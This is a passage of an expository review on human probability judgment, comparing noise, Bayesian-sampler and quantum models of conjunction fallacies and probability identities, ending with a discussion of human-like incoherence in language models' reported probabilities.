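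The same parts explain how a decision can affect a later estimate. The University of Warwick's *SAMPLING* project summarises two experiments with 200 adults in which people first compared a quantity with a given number and then estimated it. Their estimates moved toward distant numbers and away from nearby ones. In the model, the search starts at the given number, so a distant one still influences the samples when the search ends. When the number is nearby, likely answers lie on both sides of it, and the search ends only once the samples favour one side. People then reuse these one-sided samples for their estimate.

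Autocorrelation also fits experiments in which people try to reproduce the same interval, such as one second, hundreds of times. Their estimates drift, and each estimate is correlated with many earlier ones, not just the previous one. In the model, each search starts where the last one ended.

Zhu and colleagues aimed to reproduce the direction of these effects, not their exact size. Most of the effects were well known before they built the model, so the matches are weaker evidence than successful new predictions. But a single set of parameter values produced all the effects, and few other models cover probabilities, choices, confidence and response times together.

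Autocorrelation changes the sample size implied by the mean-variance curve. Correlated samples carry less information than independent ones, and in these simulations 100 correlated samples carried about as much as 17 independent ones. The 2.7 draws in the first weather experiment could therefore be about 16 correlated samples. If people treat all 16 as separate evidence when they adjust the count, the same d implies a β of about 1.4 instead of 0.24, which would no longer closely match the prior estimated from language.

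### Scatter and coherence

An inverted U is good evidence that the randomness arises while people are forming an estimate, and sampling is a simple explanation for the curve. The curve is not evidence that the samples come from a coherent distribution, because it relates the variance of the answers to each question to their mean, and coherence depends on how the answers to different questions fit together.

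Suppose a woman estimates the probability that Linda is a bank teller by imagining five people like her, drawn from a population in which 10% are bank tellers. When the question mentions feminism, she imagines a different population, in which 20% are feminist bank tellers. If she counts correctly and reports the raw proportions, her repeated answers will have standard deviations of 13 and 18 points. Both are on the curve for five draws, even though the two latent probabilities violate the conjunction rule.

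The same reasoning applies to the inverted U that Zhu and Griffiths found in language models' repeated estimates.

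## Conjunction fallacies as a test of the noise accounts

The conjunction fallacy is the hardest case for theories that assume a coherent latent distribution. In such a distribution, "A and B" is never more probable than A. Any readout that treats all events alike, and whose average report rises with an event's probability, preserves this order on average. So if people reliably rate the conjunction higher, either the readout treats conjunctions differently or the latent distribution is incoherent.

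### The 50% limit

With a single noise rate, the average report for "A and B" can't exceed the average for A. Fallacies are most frequent when A never occurs without B, because A and "A and B" then have the same latent probability. Either report is equally likely to be higher in that case, so the conjunction gets the higher report at most half the time. The same limit applies to the Bayesian sampler if people draw the same number of cases for both questions.

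The limit rises to two-thirds if researchers count a fallacy whenever the conjunction is rated more likely than at least one of its parts. When all three events have the same latent probability, the conjunction gets the lowest of the three reports a third of the time. The 49% in the first weather experiment is below both limits, but the 85% in Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem is above both. Costello and Watts acknowledged in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016) that their original model couldn't produce a rate that high.

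### Extra noise for conjunctions

They solved the problem with the higher noise rate for combined events, d + Δd. Suppose a woman's latent probabilities are 5% for A and 4% for "A and B", and her noise rates are 0.1 for single events and 0.2 for conjunctions. Her average report is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 14% for A and 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.2 = 22% for "A and B". If she reads ten remembered cases for each question, she will commit the fallacy about 58% of the time. If she reads 100, she will commit it about 93% of the time, because a larger sample reduces the scatter in her reports but not the bias.

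In the Bayesian sampler, she gets the same averages if β is 1 and she draws eight cases for A and three for "A and B". Her average answer is (8 × 0.05 + 1)/10 = 14% for A and (3 × 0.04 + 1)/5 = 22% for "A and B". She commits the fallacy about 70% of the time, usually when she finds no example of either event and so answers 10% for A and 20% for "A and B".

In general, the conjunction has the higher average when:

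Δd(1 − 2P(A and B)) > (1 − 2d)(P(A) − P(A and B))

In the example, the left side is 0.092 and the right side is 0.008. The condition holds only if the conjunction's latent probability is below 50%, because extra noise lowers the average report of anything more likely than that. A must also rarely occur without B.

### Is there independent evidence for the extra noise?

Costello and Watts argue that classifying a day as "cold and rainy" gives more opportunities for error because it takes two decisions, one for each part. But if the woman counted a day only when she read it both as cold and as rainy, she would also have read every day in that count as cold. Her average for "cold and rainy" would then be no higher than her average for "cold". For it to be higher, she must wrongly count more days that don't fit, and requiring two positive readings makes this less likely. Costello and Watts get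 their result by assuming that the extra errors are equally likely in both directions.

In the Bayesian sampler, people recall or imagine fewer cases when the event is more complicated. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the sample sizes for simple and complicated events separately from the judgments they are meant to explain.

Costello and Watts looked for direct evidence in two experiments by Jiaying Zhao and colleagues, each with 45 people. Participants saw 20 coloured shapes and estimated, for example, what share were squares or red squares. Estimates varied more between people for combinations than for single attributes, and the typical error was 8 points for combinations and 3 for single attributes. A noise rate of 0.05 and a Δd of 0.04 fitted best. But when the true share of a combination was 40%, the average estimates were 50% and 51%, while the fitted model gives 42%. Misreading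 can move averages toward 50% but not past it, so these errors look more like a general tendency to overestimate combinations.

The addition identity provides better evidence. If estimates for combined events have extra noise, the identity should be positive when the two single probabilities add up to more than 1 and negative when they add up to less. Costello and Watts checked this for the 12 weather pairs in their first experiment, separately for people who gave probabilities and people who gave numbers of days. The sign matched the prediction in 19 of 24 cases, and the identity correlated at 0.58 with the sum of the two single estimates. Shared errors could inflate this correlation, because the identity includes the single estimates. But the identity also correlated at 0.43 with the sum of the two combined estimates, and shared errors would lower that correlation, because the identity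 subtracts the combined estimates.

These averages imply a Δd of roughly 0.04, so a conjunction's average can exceed that of its part by at most about 4 points. That is too small to explain the 13-point gap between "cloudy and sleety" and "sleety", or the 9-point gap for Linda in the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues.

### Why fallacy rates differ between items

A good theory should also explain why some conjunctions rarely produce the fallacy. In 1996, John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon reported fallacy rates from 6.6% to 83.9% for 29 conjunctions based on ten scenarios, including the Linda scenario. The rates were highest when one part of the conjunction was likely and the other unlikely.

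The noise model predicts this pattern. If 90% of women like Linda are feminists, at most 10% can be bank tellers who aren't feminists, so the latent probabilities of "bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" must be close. Two unlikely events may seldom occur together, which leaves a larger gap between the probability of the conjunction and that of each event. When both events are likely, their conjunction often has a probability above 50%, and extra noise then lowers its average estimate.

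People also commit the fallacy more often when the two events are linked. Tversky and Kahneman asked whether it was more probable that a man, Mr F., had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The fallacy rate was 58%. It fell to 29% when the man over 55 was instead an unrelated man, Mr G. Heart attacks are more common among older men, so the first conjunction is more probable than the second and closer in probability to the heart attack alone.

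Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found in 1991 that people committed the conjunction fallacy just as often when a conjunction was about two people (such as Linda being a feminist and Bill playing jazz) as when it was about one. The representativeness heuristic can't easily explain this, because a conjunction about two people doesn't describe a single person who could resemble a typical member of a group. The fallacy rates depended on the probabilities of the parts, as the noise model predicts.

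Costello and Watts tested whether the model could match Fisk and Pidgeon's fallacy rates by simulating people who read 250 items from memory with a d of 0.05 and a Δd of 0.015. In the Bayesian sampler with a β of 1, these noise levels correspond to about 18 cases for single events and 13 for conjunctions. The table shows average fallacy rates, with single fallacies in the first two columns of figures and double fallacies in the last two.

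| Parts of the conjunction | Single, people | Single, simulation | Double, people | Double, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both likely | 36.5% | 32.3% | 19.3% | 3.1% |
| One likely, one unlikely | 61.2% | 57.2% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Both unlikely | 29.7% | 30.5% | 4.9% | 1.7% |

The close match for single fallacies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Costello and Watts chose the latent probability of each conjunction to fit its observed fallacy rate. They argued in response to this concern that the model could fit only a tiny fraction of possible results, because each probability could vary only within a range of about 15 points. But lowering a conjunction's latent probability by just five points can take the simulated rate from its maximum of almost 70% to below 5%. The model could therefore have matched most of the rates whatever they were.

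The simulation didn't match people's average estimates for the ten conjunctions with one likely and one unlikely part. People rated these conjunctions 4 to 21 points higher on average than the unlikely part, while the simulated gap was never more than about one point. A larger Δd wouldn't solve this. The average estimate for a conjunction can't be lower than d + Δd, and the average for one conjunction of two unlikely events was 8%. If the noise rates are the same for all items, d + Δd can therefore be at most 8%. No gap could then exceed 8 points, but six of the ten gaps do.

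Costello and Watts expect noise to vary with the complexity of the events and the task. This could account for the larger gaps, but without a separate measure of complexity, it doesn't predict which conjunctions will have them.

### Music lessons and umbrellas

In the usual fallacy items, the added event is both probable and supported by the description or the other event. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, separated these two properties. They told participants that a person had a degree in violin performance and asked which of three hypotheses was most probable: that the person was an expert mountaineer, a mountaineer who gave music lessons, or a mountaineer who owned an umbrella.

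Most participants judged that a mountaineer with a violin degree was more likely to own an umbrella than to give music lessons. But they also judged that the degree supported giving lessons more than owning an umbrella. Philosophers call this support inductive confirmation, which means that the evidence makes a hypothesis more probable. According to *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?*, 83% of the fallacious answers were for music lessons and 17% for the umbrella. The result was similar without a description. When the options were that someone was Swiss, was Swiss and could ski, or was Swiss and had a driving licence, 79% of the fallacious answers were for skiing, although participants thought a Swiss person was more likely to have a licence.

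Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, argued from such findings that noise doesn't explain the fallacy. If two conjunctions have the same noise rate and sample size, the less probable one can't be chosen more often. Suppose the latent probabilities are 5% that someone is a mountaineer, 4.5% that they are a mountaineer with an umbrella, and 2.5% that they are a mountaineer who gives lessons. With a noise rate of 0.1 for the single event and 0.2 for the conjunctions, the average reports are 14%, 22.7% and 21.5%. Both conjunctions produce the fallacy, but the one with the umbrella should do so slightly more often.

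Crupi and Tentori also pointed out that even if noise explained the conjunction fallacy, people's judgments would still be systematically biased. Costello and Watts agree, and call the underlying process rational, not the estimates it produces.

Costello and Watts replied in 2016. In a later summary of this reply, Costello and colleagues wrote that the model can reproduce the findings with a range of reasonable values for d and Δd, and that other experiments seem to contradict the confirmation account. They described the model as "at least potentially consistent" with the results.

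One way to reconcile them is to assume that people's latent probabilities have the opposite order from their stated ones. Suppose a woman thinks that 60% of violin graduates give lessons and 90% own umbrellas. She also thinks that 5% are mountaineers, 4% are mountaineers who give lessons and 3% are mountaineers who own umbrellas. In the noise model with d = 0.1, most of the people she reads as mountaineers are not mountaineers. On average, she therefore estimates a 63% chance that a mountaineer gives lessons and a 75% chance that a mountaineer owns an umbrella, although her latent probabilities are 80% and 60%.

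But it would be strange to believe that these mountaineers are more likely to give music lessons than to own an umbrella. The explanation also requires the noise model's two-step account of conditional judgments, which fitted worse than the sampler's in Powell's analysis. The average reports for the two conjunctions would be 22.4% and 21.8%, too close to produce an 83% to 17% split unless people drew thousands of cases. The models could instead include more noise or fewer cases for the conjunction with music lessons, but nothing suggests that giving lessons is harder to recognise or imagine than owning an umbrella.

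The objection therefore succeeds against a noise model that adds the same amount of noise to every conjunction. But it doesn't establish that confirmation causes the fallacy, because music lessons are also more relevant to mention about a violinist than an umbrella is. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, varied the design to make the added event relevant without changing its probability or confirmation, and the fallacy rate rose.

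Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, asked 80 people to judge both probabilities and degrees of support. In the three scenarios with a description, including the violinist, people who thought the description supported the added event more strongly were not significantly more likely to commit the fallacy. However, the study had no alternative like the umbrella, so it doesn't contradict the finding that people prefer the conjunction with music lessons.

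### When both parts seem less likely

A double conjunction fallacy occurs when someone judges "A and B" more probable than A and also more probable than B. For this to happen on average, the condition for a reversal must hold for the more probable part as well. That part's latent probability can exceed the conjunction's by no more than:

Δd(1 − 2P(A and B)) / (1 − 2d)

With d and Δd both at 0.1, the limit is 11.5 points for a conjunction with a latent probability of 4%, 5 points at 30% and zero at 50%. Both events must therefore have latent probabilities below 50%, and the probability of either one occurring without the other can't exceed the limit. The same condition applies to the Bayesian sampler when its sample sizes give the same values of d and Δd. For other pairs, double fallacies can occur only by chance. If the conjunction and its parts share one noise rate and one sample size, chance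 can produce double fallacies at most a third of the time, because the conjunction is then no more likely than either part to get the highest of the three reports.

*Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment* (Crupi, Elia and colleagues, 2018) cites an example from Tversky and Kahneman that exceeds this limit. Peter, a young runner, had already run a mile in 4:06. Of the people asked about his next race, 48% thought he was more likely to both run the second half in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes than to achieve either one of these. The models can explain this with enough extra noise, because both achievements are unlikely and a runner who manages one will often manage the other. Crupi and colleagues also found the same double fallacy in physicians' judgments about diagnosis and prognosis.

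Fisk and Pidgeon's results are harder to explain. Double fallacies were most common for pairs of likely events, at 19.3%, although the models allow them on average only for unlikely events. Chance could produce this rate if people's reports varied more than in the simulation, which used 250 items per judgment and so had little random variation. But more variation would make the simulation fit the single fallacies worse. With only ten items per judgment, the one-point difference that produced the simulation's highest single-fallacy rates would have almost no effect, and those rates would fall to about half at most.

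## Rival processes that give similar answers

Costello and Watts took their results on the probability identities as evidence that people count cases. But an identity only measures how the errors in several answers add up, and very different ways of answering can produce the same totals.

### Constant answers

Suppose someone answers 50% to every question. The addition identity then gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, identities with one surplus positive term give 0.5, and those with two give 1. The averages for real people judging the weather were about 0, 0.25 and 0.5, so this person's answers show an exaggerated version of the human pattern, although they contain no information about the weather. In the noise model, this is the limiting case where d reaches 0.5 and reading a memory is no more accurate than tossing a coin.

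Any other constant c gives 0, c and 2c. Someone who always answered 25% would match the weather averages almost exactly but fail the complement rule, because their answers for an event and its opposite would add up to 50%.

People don't give the same answer for every event. In the first weather experiment, average answers ranged from 17% for "thundery" to 75% for "cloudy". But people might mix real estimates with uninformative ones. A woman who reports her latent probability half the time and says 50% the other half would average 0.5P(A) + 0.25. This is the noise model's formula with d = 0.25, although she hasn't misread anything. However, her repeated answers would vary most for very rare and very common events, whereas people's answers vary most in the middle of the scale.

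### Averaging the parts

People might also judge a combined event by averaging their estimates for its parts. Suppose that for "and" questions the man gives a weight w to the less likely part and 1 − w to the other, and that for "or" questions he gives w to the more likely part. With w = 0.7, and estimates of 30% for "sunny" and 40% for "windy", he answers:

- Sunny and windy: 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 40% = 33%
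- Sunny or windy: 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 30% = 37%

The two answers add up to 70%, and so do the estimates for "sunny" and "windy". Each estimate's weights across the two questions sum to one, so the addition identity is exactly zero for any w. It would be zero even if the man had guessed the chances of sun and wind. He never considers how often sun and wind occur together, so his answers don't come from a joint distribution.

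The rule also reproduces the rest of the pattern. He takes "not sunny" as 70% and "not windy" as 60%, so he gives "windy and not sunny" 49% and "sunny and not windy" 39%. The other identity that averaged close to zero in the experiments is then 0.30 + 0.49 − 0.40 − 0.39 = 0. The four identities with one surplus term each give 0.42, and those with two each give 0.84.

The psychologists Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman made this objection in a 2016 comment on Costello and Watts's work. They showed that all the predictions Costello and Watts had tested also follow if people combine probabilities with a heuristic, so the results can't refute heuristic theories. They also listed earlier findings that they thought the noise model fitted badly. Costello and Watts answered both them and Crupi and Tentori in one reply. But even if the noise model can explain those findings, an averaging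 rule still predicts the same identities.

Other results do count against averaging. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers being averaged, yet for four of the 12 weather pairs the mean estimate for the conjunction was lower than the means for both parts. The means were 74% for "cold" and 72% for "windy", for example, but 64% for "cold and windy". Averaging could produce this only if people estimated the parts afresh for each question. The lower of two fluctuating estimates, by contrast, is on average below both of their means. If both estimates average 73% and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the lower one averages about 62%.

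Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* that averaging also ignores any link between the events. It can't explain why people committed the conjunction fallacy twice as often when the man with the heart attack and the man over 55 were the same person as when they were different men. Averaging also doesn't specify how people answer conditional questions, so the noise model's successful predictions for those questions are better evidence for counting than the addition identity is.

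### Quantum probability

A more radical alternative keeps a formal theory of probability but drops the coherent latent distribution. In 2011, the psychologist Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues proposed that people's judgments follow the probability rules of quantum theory. They borrowed only the mathematics and did not suggest the brain is a quantum computer. Their central idea is that judging one event changes the state of mind in which a person judges the next.

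The model represents a state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a line. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line. Giving an answer turns the arrow onto that answer's line, and the next judgment starts from the arrow's new position.

Suppose a participant reads about Linda, and the participant's arrow is then 30° from the "feminist" line and 75° from the "bank teller" line, with the two lines 45° apart. If the participant judges "bank teller" directly, the probability is cos² 75°, or about 7%. For "feminist and bank teller", the participant first judges "feminist", with probability cos² 30° = 75%. From the "feminist" line, the probability of "bank teller" is cos² 45° = 50%, so the probability of the conjunction is 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5%. The participant commits the conjunction fallacy because thinking of Linda as a feminist makes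 it easier to see her as a bank teller too.

No joint distribution could produce these numbers. By the same method, the probability of "not a feminist, and a bank teller" is 0.25 × 0.50 = 12.5%. Every bank teller either is or isn't a feminist, so in a joint distribution the two conjunctions would add up to the 7% for "bank teller", but here they add up to 50%. Quantum theorists call this difference interference. It occurs only for incompatible questions, which a person can't consider at the same time. Compatible questions don't affect each other, and the ordinary rules of probability apply to them.

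The order of judgment matters for incompatible questions. Judging "bank teller" first would give the conjunction a probability of only about 3%. The 2011 model assumes that people judge a cause before its effect, and otherwise start with the more likely event. The conjunction can't be more probable than the event judged first, so interference can make it more probable than the second event but can't produce a double fallacy, in which it is more probable than both.

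Huang and colleagues think reasoning of this kind might save effort. Twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million possible combinations of outcomes, and a full joint distribution assigns a probability to each. A person could avoid working out all these probabilities by keeping their judgments coherent within small groups of compatible questions and moving from one group to another.

The model's best evidence comes from surveys in which earlier questions affect later answers. It predicts that the same share of people will answer two questions alike, both yes or both no, whichever question comes first. Zheng Wang and Busemeyer tested this prediction in 2013, and Costello and colleagues accept that it holds very reliably. Their own model treats each estimate as separate, so it doesn't predict order effects. They suggest extending it by assuming that recently recalled cases are more likely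 to enter the next sample.

### Four tests of the 2011 model

Costello and colleagues compared the two theories in four experiments. They reused the first weather experiment to test compatibility. Weather events should be compatible because people often experience them together and judge them from the same background knowledge. The quantum model therefore predicts few conjunction fallacies, but the fallacy rates for the 12 pairs ranged from 37% to 66%.

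Costello and colleagues tested whether the events were compatible by comparing people who thought A more likely than B with people who thought the opposite. If the events were incompatible, the two groups should judge them in different orders and give different estimates for "A and B". The estimates differed significantly for only one pair, "sunny" and "sleety", which also had the lowest fallacy rate. This test is indirect. The quantum model also allows some fallacies from random error, but random error alone can't explain the three pairs for which the average estimate for "A and B" was significantly higher than the average for the less likely event.

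The second weather experiment provided a more direct test. For any pair of events, these two identities contain the same interference term with opposite signs:

- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)
- P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A)

In the 2011 model, the averages of the two identities must therefore be either both zero or of opposite sign, but both were positive for all nine pairs. The model also predicts that the identities add up to zero, but their sum averaged about 0.5. This result doesn't depend on whether the events are compatible.

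In the third experiment, 19 students judged linked future events. According to the quantum model, people should judge the cause first and so commit fallacies only relative to the effect. But the fallacy rate was 34% relative to causes and 30% relative to effects.

The fourth experiment used a ranking task like the original Linda problem. Costello and colleagues recruited 100 Americans online and analysed answers from the 85 who passed an attention check. In one scenario, a 60-year-old electrician had recently won 10 million dollars in the lottery and might retire within five years. Across six scenarios, people ranked the conjunction above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13% of the time. In cases where the participant had rated the causal link as strong, both rates were 17%. These rates are low enough that random error could explain many of the fallacies, so the identities are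 stronger evidence against the model.

The results rule out the 2011 model as a complete account of people's answers, but the underlying probabilities could still be quantum. Ordinary misreading can make both identities positive, although Costello and colleagues saw no way for added noise to do this, because it would have to reverse the sign of one but not the other. Suppose the interference term is 0.10 and people misread at a rate of d = 0.25. Misreading halves the interference and adds 0.25 to each identity, so the identities average 0.30 and 0.20 instead of 0.10 and −0.10.

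This extended model still predicts that the two identities will differ for effects but not for causes. In the experiment with future events, the identities averaged 0.41 and 0.31 for causes, and both averaged 0.36 for effects. This pattern is the opposite of the prediction, though 19 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

### The Quantum Sequential Sampler

Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues developed a model of this general kind, the Quantum Sequential Sampler. It replaces the noise model's coherent probabilities with quantum ones and adds a new way of turning probabilities into judgments. A parameter sets the size of the interference, and when it is zero, the underlying probabilities follow the ordinary rules of probability.

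The readout is a random walk along the response scale from 0 to 100. A person starts at a position that is equally likely to be above or below 50, then moves up or down one point at a time. Upward steps are more frequent when the underlying probability is high, and downward steps when it is low. A bias parameter b can make steps in one direction more frequent for every question. After a fixed time, the person reports the current position.

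Huang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the average answer, in which α is the influence of the underlying probability:

Expected estimate of A ≈ 0.5 + α(2P(A) − 1) + b

If b is zero, this is the noise model's formula with d = 0.5 − α. The new term, b, shifts all answers up or down by the same amount. With α = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the average answer is 48% for an event with a probability of 30% and 72% for its complement. These add up to 120%, or 1 + 2b, whereas in the noise model and the Bayesian sampler they must add up to 100%.

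### The 2020 election study

Huang and colleagues tested the model just before the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited 1,451 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks and analysed the answers of 1,162, after excluding those who failed an attention check, appeared to be bots or gave incomplete data. Each person made 78 judgments about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win in three states. Half the sample judged Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and the rest judged Georgia, Montana and Nevada. The questions covered single states and pairs of states, including conjunctions, disjunctions and conditional probabilities.

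Most surprisingly, people's estimates violated the complement rule. Their average estimates for Biden and Trump winning the same state added up to well over 100%, even though they judged all the single states together at the start. The same happened for combined and conditional events. Across all complementary pairs, 72% of the sums were above 100%, and the average was about 120%. Any allowance participants made for a third candidate would have lowered the sums.

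Earlier experiments on the weather found no such excess. The difference may arise because the election questions asked about a Biden win and a Trump win instead of an event and its negation. Huang and colleagues also suggest that a Trump supporter might expect Biden to win Michigan but be reluctant to give Trump a low chance. In that case, part of the bias comes from a decision about what to communicate, as in the speech-act account of surveys.

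People also committed many fallacies. They rated 59.4% of conjunctions as more likely than at least one of their parts, and 36.7% as more likely than both. They rated 53% of disjunctions as less likely than at least one part. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, committed fewer fallacies.

These rates are close to what random answers would give. People setting the slider at random would rate the conjunction above at least one of its parts about 67% of the time and above both about 33% of the time. The survey took about 25 minutes and paid $2.25, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of engagement. Participants can't all have answered at random, because every model they fitted described the answers much better than random guessing did. But inattention may have contributed to the double fallacies,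 which were far more frequent than in Fisk and Pidgeon's study.

The experimenters also asked about every conjunction in both orders, such as "Trump wins Ohio and Biden wins Michigan" and "Biden wins Michigan and Trump wins Ohio". The order made almost no difference. This fits the assumption that people always judge the more likely event first, but it also fits any model in which order has no effect.

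### Which part of the model does the work?

Huang and colleagues compared their model with the Bayesian sampler in two ways. They first fitted both models to all 78 answers from each person, with a penalty for extra parameters. Then they withheld either the conjunctions or the disjunctions, fitted the models to the remaining answers and tested how well each model predicted the withheld ones. Lower scores in the table mean a better fit.

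| Model | All answers | Withheld conjunctions | Withheld disjunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum Sequential Sampler | 616.5 | 183.8 | 209.6 |
| The same model without interference | 618.3 | 185.8 | 217.0 |
| Bayesian sampler | 662.9 | 231.2 | 204.7 |
| Random guessing | 718.4 | – | – |

The full model beat the Bayesian sampler by 46 points on all answers, and the version without interference beat the sampler by 45, so almost all of the improvement came from the new readout. The Bayesian sampler was slightly better on average at predicting withheld disjunctions.

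Interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of the 1,162 participants, compared with about 58 expected by chance. It also improved the predictions for 58% of people when the researchers withheld conjunctions and for 60% when they withheld disjunctions. But the version without interference treats conjunctions exactly like single events, whereas the noise model and the Bayesian sampler add noise or reduce the sample size for them. The comparison shows that many people's answers to combined questions need some special treatment. To show that this treatment has to be quantum, the researchers would also have had to combine the new readout with extra noise for conjunctions.

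The comparison with the Bayesian sampler is also indirect, because it used a modified version of the sampler. In the original, a person who draws five cases can give only six different answers, so an answer one point away from any of these would be impossible. Huang and colleagues avoided this by assuming that people report a random value from the updated distribution instead of its mean. They did not add an upward shift like b, so the sampler could not match the sums of 120%. The later autocorrelated version of the sampler gives almost the same averages and would have the same problem.

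On the older weather data, where complementary answers did add up to about 100%, the two models performed almost equally well, scoring 1,607 for the Bayesian sampler and 1,610 for the quantum model.

In a conference paper on the election data, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) tested 16 "normality identities", which are combinations of probabilities that should add up to one. The quantum model again did better than the noise model and the Bayesian sampler. The other two models did not fit the average sums well, or the way the sums changed with people's scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. For two of the identities, the sums also crossed one, which neither model can reproduce. When the sum combines the probabilities of single and combined events, reducing the noise in these models brings it closer to one but never past it.

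### When four chances add up to more than two

One of these sums sets a limit for the noise models. Exactly one of four things must happen: Biden wins both Ohio and Michigan, only Ohio, only Michigan, or neither. The four probabilities should add up to one. In the noise model, the four average answers add up to:

(1 − 2d) × 1 + 4d = 1 + 2d

Here d, the noise rate for conjunctions, is below one half, so the average sum must be below 2. The same limit applies to the Bayesian sampler. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with future events, the average sums were between 1.60 and 1.88, which is high but within the limit.

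For 553 participants in the election study, whom Imannezhad and colleagues compared with GPT-5, the reported mean absolute deviation of the sums from 1 is 1.25. The average sum was therefore no higher than 2.25, but it could have been lower, because an absolute deviation also includes random error. For example, if one person's answers add up to 0 and another's to 2, the mean absolute deviation is 1 even though the average sum is exactly 1.

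Random error can't fully explain the figure either, if the errors in the four answers are independent. In the noise model, the deviation is largest when d approaches one half and people base each answer on a single case. Each answer is then equally likely to be 0% or 100%. The table lists the possible results.

| Answers of 100% | Probability | Deviation of the sum from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1 |
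| 1 | 4/16 | 0 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 1 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3 |

The mean absolute deviation is 18/16, or 1.125. Neither the noise model nor the Bayesian sampler can exceed this when errors are independent and d is the same for all four conjunctions, even if d differs between people. So the figure counts against both models in their standard form, not only against particular estimates of the noise rate.

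A sum above 2 for the four conjunctions doesn't count against a coherent latent distribution. People's errors may not be independent, since someone who tends to answer high will do so on all four questions. People's estimates for complementary events sum to about 120%, which suggests an upward shift of about 10 points per answer. Adding this shift to the noise model raises the average sum by 0.4, and its limit from 2 to 2.4. Someone who answered 56% to every question would have a sum of 2.24, which is 1.24 above the coherent total of 1, whatever they believed about Ohio and Michigan.

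## Human-like patterns in language models' reported probabilities

In the weather experiments, the error in people's estimates for each probability identity depended on how many more positive than negative terms the identity had, and people's repeated answers varied most in the middle of the scale. Zhu and Griffiths found both patterns in language models. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But Zhu and Griffiths attributed the patterns to next-word prediction itself, which newer models also use.

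Half of their 24 pairs of events concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025. The others concerned politics and society, for example, whether Britain and Greece would have left the European Union by 2025. They asked each model for the probability of each single event, the conjunction, the disjunction and each event without the other, and told it to reply only with a number between 0 and 1.

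Both patterns appeared in all four models. The larger models' identities deviated less from zero, and their variance curves were lower and wider, which in the Bayesian sampler would mean larger samples and a weaker prior.

Constant answers of 50% would produce the same pattern in the identities, but Zhu and Griffiths ruled them out because the models' answers varied. Answers scattered around 50% regardless of the question would also produce the pattern. The inverted U shows that the answers did depend on the event, though a mixture of real estimates and uninformative answers could still produce the pattern in the identities. The curve is only approximate because each variance was calculated from five answers.

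### From next-word prediction to the Bayesian sampler

Zhu and Griffiths argued that a model trained to predict the next word is implicitly doing Bayesian inference. They relied on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti about exchangeable observations, meaning observations whose order doesn't matter. Predicting the next observation in such a series is equivalent to inferring a hidden quantity θ and averaging over its possible values:

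P(next word | prompt) = ∫ P(next word | θ) P(θ | prompt) dθ

For a question about rain, θ is the latent probability of rain, and the next word is the number that the model reports. The argument needs three assumptions:

- Exchangeability: the theorem applies to the words of the prompt.
- Truthful reporting: if the latent probability is 0.3, the model writes "0.3". The chance that it writes a number is then the weight it gives to that value of θ.
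- Mode close to mean: at temperature 0 the model writes the most probable number, which is the mode of the distribution of θ. Zhu and Griffiths assumed that this is close to the mean.

The mean is what a person reports in the Bayesian sampler, where the remembered cases play the part of the prompt.

Exchangeability fails for ordinary sentences because word order affects meaning. "Rainy but not cold" and "cold but not rainy" contain the same words but describe different events. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledged that the assumption may not strictly hold for words, but thought it a useful approximation at the level of meaning.

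It is also doubtful that models report their probabilities truthfully. The two readouts of Qwen3.8-27B gave different probabilities for the same statements, so they can't both be truthful. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes a method for extracting coherent probabilities from models' internal representations and suggests that models may lose information when they put a probability into words.

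The third assumption removes the bias that the argument is supposed to explain. The table shows the mean and mode of the distribution that results when a person draws eight cases and has a β of 1.

| Cases in which the event occurred | Raw frequency | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 80% |
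| 8 of 8 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The mode equals the raw frequency, which is coherent on average, so someone who reported it would show no pull toward 50%. With a β below 1, the mode can be even more extreme than the raw frequency. The argument therefore applies better to the average of many answers at temperature 1, which approaches the mean, than to the single most probable answer.

Even then, the theorem doesn't predict the incoherence. The Bayesian sampler produces incoherent averages because it applies the same symmetric prior to single and combined events. The theorem doesn't imply that a language model has such a prior, and a prior that was consistent across events would give coherent answers.

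The scatter also has a different source. A person in the Bayesian sampler draws new cases for each answer, whereas a model that receives the same prompt five times has the same evidence every time. If the model reports truthfully at temperature 1, its answers are random draws from the distribution of θ. For an event that occurred in none of eight cases, these answers average 10% with a standard deviation of 9 points, while a person in the Bayesian sampler who drew those cases would always answer 10%. If every prompt carried the same amount of evidence, the model's scatter would still follow an inverted U, but the curve would reach zero only at 0% and 100%, as in the noise model.

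### The martingale objection

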